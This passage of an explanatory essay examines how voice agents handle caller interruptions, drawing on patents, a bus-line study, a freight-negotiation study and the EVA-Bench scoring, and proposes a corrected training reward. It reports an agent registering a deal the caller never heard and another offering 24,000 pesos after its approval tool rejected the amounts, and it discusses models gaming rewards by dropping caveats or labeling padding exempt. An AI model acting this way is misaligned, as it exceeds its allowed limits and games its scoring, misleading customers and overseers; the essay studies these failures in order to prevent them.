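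The short message addresses the worry that the system isn't listening, but it takes time. Suppose the bank's customer says "yes" after the fee, about five seconds into the 22-word prompt. The system says, "I heard you, but please listen to this first," and replays everything. She has listened for 17 seconds instead of eight. Replaying only the caveat and the question would cut the total to about 12 seconds.

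False barge-ins are a bigger problem, because a cough isn't a reserved word and would trigger the same message and replay. On a noisy line, a caller who hasn't said anything could be told several times to listen.

Pieraccini and colleagues' patent reports no trial of their method, so it doesn't show that the method helps callers. They explain that a company would want it because automated calls cost less than human agents, and callers who doubt that a machine can help often interrupt early to ask for a person. An "important" prompt could therefore be one that tries to persuade these callers to stay with the machine.

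The designer also chooses the reserved words and what each one does. If "operator" is not on the list, or triggers a help message instead of a transfer, a caller who asks for a person will hear the same prompt again. A bank could use this method to deliver a caveat or to wear down callers who want to speak to someone.

### Pausing and resuming

Selfridge and colleagues designed their system for the Pittsburgh bus line to recover from noise without lecturing the caller. While a prompt plays, the recognizer keeps guessing what it is hearing and estimates how likely each guess is to survive as more audio arrives. The system uses these scores in three stages:

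- **Speaking.** If a guess scores above a threshold, the system pauses the prompt.
- **Silent.** If no new guess passes the threshold within a set time, the system resumes the prompt from a word slightly before the point where the sound began.
- **Complete.** When the recognizer produces its final result, the system moves on only if the result lets it take a useful next step. Otherwise, it finishes the prompt.

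The standard system stopped at "Ok, sixty one" and asked the caller to name a bus route. The new one would say, "Ok, sixty one... sixty one C. Where are you leaving from?"

It also adapts to noise. If R is a running count of resumptions, the score threshold and the waiting time in seconds are

threshold = 0.17 × R, wait = max(0.1, 1 − 0.1 × R).

Each resumption adds 1 to R, and each prompt that plays without a pause subtracts 0.2, to a minimum of zero. In one example, guesses produced by background noise scored 0.08 to 0.19, while guesses produced by a caller naming a route scored 0.40 to 0.54. After two resumptions, the threshold is 0.34, which falls between the two ranges. After three, it is 0.51, and most of the guesses from the caller's speech also fall below it, though the system can still act on her words once the recognizer has a final result.

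| Measure | Standard system | Pause-and-resume system |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,027 | 892 |
| Average response time after a barge-in | 2.61 s | 1.58 s |
| Median response time after a barge-in | 1.80 s | 1.53 s |
| Callers hung up during a step with a barge-in the system didn't understand | 48% | 33% |
| Callers hung up during a step without one | 8.4% | 7.6% |

Selfridge and colleagues used four measures of task success. The loosest counted any call that reached the bus times, and the strictest counted only calls in which the caller then moved through the list of times and immediately hung up. Across all calls, the new system did significantly better on the loosest and strictest measures and narrowly missed significance on the other two. Among callers who interrupted and reached the bus times, those using the new system got there much sooner.

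The comparison has a flaw, since the new system also did better on calls without a barge-in, where the two systems should have behaved the same. Selfridge and colleagues suspect that some noisy calls to the standard system counted as free of barge-ins because that system had barge-in switched off at certain points. They consider the comparison across all calls the fairest. None of the success measures shows whether the caller heard the right bus times.

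For the bank, this method solves only part of the problem. A television in the background would no longer cut off the caveat. But if the customer says "yes" after hearing the fee, the system recognizes her answer and moves on without finishing the prompt.

Voice agents now commonly resume speaking after noise interrupts them. LiveKit's software does this by default when it detects speech but the transcript is empty. A murmured "mm-hm" can be transcribed as words, so LiveKit also offers a model meant to distinguish murmurs from real interruptions. According to LiveKit's *Adaptive interruption handling*, this model can mistake a real interruption for a murmur near the beginning or end of the agent's turn. If the bank states the amount first, a customer's correction, such as "No, fifteen," would come near the beginning, where the model could mistake it for a murmur.

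### Putting needed content first

Moving needed content to the start of a prompt helps more callers hear it, but only one item can come first. This 21-word version of the bank's 22-word prompt puts the possible delay before the fee: "It may not arrive until tomorrow, and there's a twelve-dollar fee. Send four hundred and fifty dollars to Hill Street Rentals?"

| Item | Callers who hear it, original order | Callers who hear it, new order |
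|---|---|---|
| Amount | 95% | 83% |
| Caveat | 80% | 93% |

These figures assume the constant interruption rate of 0.03 per second from the earlier invented example. With the new order, more callers hear the caveat before they interrupt, but fewer hear the amount.

Callers who interrupt on purpose may behave differently and wait until they know what to answer, as in the US WEST experiment. The new order helps because the question comes last. But a customer who expects the question could still say "yes" as soon as she hears "Send", before she hears the wrong amount, so the bank needs to know which words she heard.

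### Recording what the caller heard

A log can record a deal on an offer that the agent never finished saying. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of three AI agents that negotiated freight prices with a recorded trucker. In one call, the trucker had asked for 18,000 pesos. The agent, built with the Pipecat framework, began, "Carlos, I can raise the offer to sixteen..." and a recorded "ok" played over it. The agent stopped and registered a deal at 16,500.

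The log contained the agent's entire message, which ended with a question about whether they had a deal, followed by the trucker's "Ok." The language model treated the "Ok" as acceptance of an offer the trucker had barely begun to hear.

This happened in 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 with an agent built on LiveKit, but in none of the 15 with GPT-Live. Across all three agents, 13 of 35 registered deals lacked the trucker's acceptance, for various reasons. These are small counts from scripted calls, and Popoca Moran and colleagues did not run statistical tests comparing the agents on these outcomes. Still, even one wrongly closed deal shows that it isn't safe to treat an "ok" during a prompt as consent.

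Current tools can split an interrupted message into the part that played and the part that didn't. With Deepgram's *Interruption Handling*, for instance, the service returns the text of both parts, but only if the developer's software reports how much audio it has played. That position matters because a speech service can produce audio faster than people can listen to it, as OpenAI's does.

Even this can overstate what the caller heard. The negotiating agents took a median of 0.3 to 1.2 seconds to stop after an interruption. At 160 words per minute, up to three more words would play while the caller was talking. A cautious bank would count an item as delivered only if its last word ended before the caller started to speak.

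Cutting unheard words from the conversation history stops the model from treating a caveat as delivered when the customer didn't hear it, but it may also remove the only reminder that the caveat still needs to be given. LiveKit's software trims the history automatically, and two of its calls in the freight study still ended in a deal after an "ok". The bank should therefore keep a separate list of needed content for each transaction.

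### Returning to missed items before acting

Suppose the customer says "yes" right after the fee in the bank's 22-word prompt. The list would look like this:

| Item | Ends at | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Amount and payee | 3.4 s | Played |
| Fee | 5.3 s | Played |
| Caveat about late arrival | 7.5 s | Missed |
| "Send it?" | 8.3 s | Missed |

The system can now say, "It may not arrive until tomorrow. Still send it?" This takes 3.4 seconds. In all, the customer hears 8.6 seconds of speech, slightly more than if she had let the first prompt finish. She doesn't have to hear the fee again, and this time she hears the question before answering.

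The bank should enforce this in the software that sends the money instead of relying on the model. That software would block a transfer until every item on the list had played and the customer had answered the question. The same rule would have stopped the deal at 16,500 pesos.

The freight study also gives a reason not to rely on the model alone. The agents had a tool that was supposed to approve each price before they said it, up to a maximum of 21,000 pesos. In one call, GPT-Live offered 24,000 pesos after the tool had rejected the amounts it tried. The model could say anything before or after using the tool. A check on the transfer itself can't prevent a wrong statement, but it can stop the transfer.

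This remedy can also annoy callers. A customer would hear the missing sentence again each time she interrupted it, so the bank needs to limit the repeats. When she reaches the limit, the system could offer to put her through to a person, or leave the transfer unsent and tell her so. Sending the money anyway would make the list pointless. The list should also stay short, because few callers will tolerate a system that repeats a sentence about opening hours until they have heard all of it.

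The bank could also text the details to the customer. She could read them after the call and might notice the extra $35 while she can still reverse the transfer. But she might be driving, calling from a landline or unable to read the screen, so the bank shouldn't assume she knows about a caveat she didn't hear just because it sent a text.

### How EVA-Bench scores short speech

The remedies described so far repair a conversation after an interruption. A company can also change how it scores replies, so that a reply no longer scores higher for leaving out needed content. The EVA-Bench test by Bogavelli and colleagues partly does this by scoring conciseness and faithfulness separately.

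An AI judge rates the conciseness of each of the agent's turns from 1 to 3, based on whether a listener could take it in at one hearing. The judge's instructions suggest two to four sentences and list four faults: filler, too many facts at once, reading out long lists, and more detail than the situation calls for. The judge must not penalize details the caller has to write down, such as a confirmation code, however long they take to say. The agent may also spell out a code with phrases like "B as in Bravo".

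The instructions protect caveats less strongly than codes. They allow "a modest increase in verbosity" when the extra words are clearly necessary for the caller to understand or act. A reasonable judge would probably accept "It may not arrive until tomorrow", but this rule leaves more to the judge's discretion than the rule for codes does.

The 12 voice systems had 213 conversations to complete, with five attempts at each. Conciseness averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, and under 1% of conversations fell below the pass mark of 0.5. Faithfulness was a much bigger problem, with 43.5% of conversations getting the lowest rating. (The researchers set the conciseness pass mark leniently, because wordiness is irritating but seldom does serious harm.)

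To check the judges, two linguists rated 63 conversations for each measure. The conciseness judge agreed with the linguists at 0.82, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, which is about as well as the linguists agreed with each other. For faithfulness, agreement was 0.84 between the judge and the linguists and 0.74 between the linguists. The linguists saw the ratings and reasoning of three AI models, including the judge's, before rating these two measures themselves, which probably raised the agreement.

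"Done, your transfer is on its way" would score very well on conciseness. The faithfulness judge is supposed to penalize it, because an agent gets the lowest rating if it takes an irreversible action without a disclosure or confirmation that its instructions require. One such failure means the whole conversation fails on accuracy. But this protects only content written into the agent's instructions. If the bank's instructions don't mention late payments, an agent that leaves out the caveat may get full marks.

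EVA-Bench also scores what the agent said, which isn't always what the caller heard. Its logs record the text sent to the speech synthesizer, not the audio that played, so the researchers can only mark where an interruption probably cut the agent off. The judges use these marks to avoid unfairly penalizing agents for words they had no chance to finish, but the scores don't show whether the bank's customer heard about the fee.

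The scoring of interruptions is more promising because, like some timing rewards for full-duplex models, it depends only on how quickly the agent stops. The agent gets full marks for stopping immediately and none if it takes two seconds or more.

### A corrected reward

A company that still wants to penalize interruptions could make three changes to the reward that subtracts p for every barge-in. It could count only interruptions that mean the caller has heard enough, exempt any that occur while needed content is playing, and require the system to deliver that content. The reward would then be

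R = S − p · E − k · M,

where S is the recorded success, as before. E is 1 if the caller interrupts because she has heard enough while the system is saying something she doesn't need, and 0 otherwise. M is the number of needed items that haven't played in full when the system acts, and k is the charge for each one. During training, the company raises k until the system delivers each kind of item in, say, at least 99% of the calls that need it.

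The table applies this to the bank's three replies, again assuming a constant interruption rate of 0.03 per second and a penalty of 1. It also assumes that every interruption means "heard enough" and that the system treats it as a "yes".

| Reply | Original penalty | Corrected penalty | Calls in which all needed content plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94 words | 0.65 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 22 words | 0.22 | 0.02 | 80% |
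| "Done, your transfer is on its way" | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0% |

With the corrected penalty, the 22-word prompt scores higher than "Done" even before any deduction for missing items, because nearly all of it is needed content. The long prompt still loses points for its padding.

The 22-word prompt falls well short of the 99% minimum, though, because one caller in five interrupts before the caveat ends. The system can reach the minimum by returning to missed items before it sends the money, which would be a reason to train it to do so.

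Each part of this reward can go wrong. Someone has to judge why a caller interrupted, because the log doesn't record her reasons. A company could sort interruptions into the three motives that Lee and colleagues gave their simulated callers. Their 79,141 artificial interruptions could help train a classifier, but the company would need to test it on real calls. Mistakes would matter less than they do under the original penalty. If the classifier mistook a cough during the caveat for "heard enough", the exemption would still apply.

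A system could also learn to be vague. The corrected reward subtracts p when a caller interrupts because they have heard enough, but nothing when a caller interrupts to ask "Which account?" An unclear prompt might therefore score better than a clear one with a few unnecessary words at the end. The company would need to score clarity separately or penalize the extra questions.

The minimum has to apply to each kind of content separately. Suppose every caller needs the fee and one in 100 also needs the caveat. A system that always states the fee and never gives the caveat delivers 100 of every 101 needed items, or 99.0%, which would meet an overall minimum of 99%.

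### Who decides what is exempt

The exemption gives people inside the company a reason to call their own sentences essential. Compliance staff may be blamed for a missing warning but seldom for a long call. The sales team may want callers to hear an offer. Nuance's guide includes advertisements among the prompts that callers must hear in full, and a SpeechCycle-style "important" prompt could be a request to stay with the automated system.

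Exempt speech can also make the penalty look better. Suppose that five departments each add a five-second exempt sentence before a ten-second answer. Without those sentences, 26% of callers would interrupt the answer. With them, 53% would interrupt during the exempt part, without penalty, and only 12% would interrupt the answer. The penalty would fall by more than half even though the reply had grown from 10 to 35 seconds.

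The company can prevent this by subtracting a small amount from the reward for every second of speech, exempt or not. Under the original reward, this time penalty would have further encouraged dropping the caveat. Here the minimum delivery rate should keep the caveat in, so the penalty mostly encourages shorter wording. Once the company penalizes both time and missing content, it may not need the interruption penalty. Designers could still use barge-ins to find prompts to review.

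Pressure to shorten wording can also make it too vague. "Timing may vary" is half as long as "It may not arrive until tomorrow" but much less useful to someone whose rent is due today. The company should check that callers understand the wording of important items before approving it, and count an item as delivered only if it was given in that wording or a tested equivalent.

The model shouldn't decide what is exempt, because it could raise its own score by labeling padding as exempt. A team whose bonus depends on shorter calls shouldn't decide either. The bank could have someone outside the sales and call-center teams decide and give a reason for each item, using the tests described earlier for confirmations and caveats and naming the duty owed to the caller for disclosures.

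The list should also state when each item applies, so that the same customer doesn't hear the caveat about late arrival again when she pays her rent next month.
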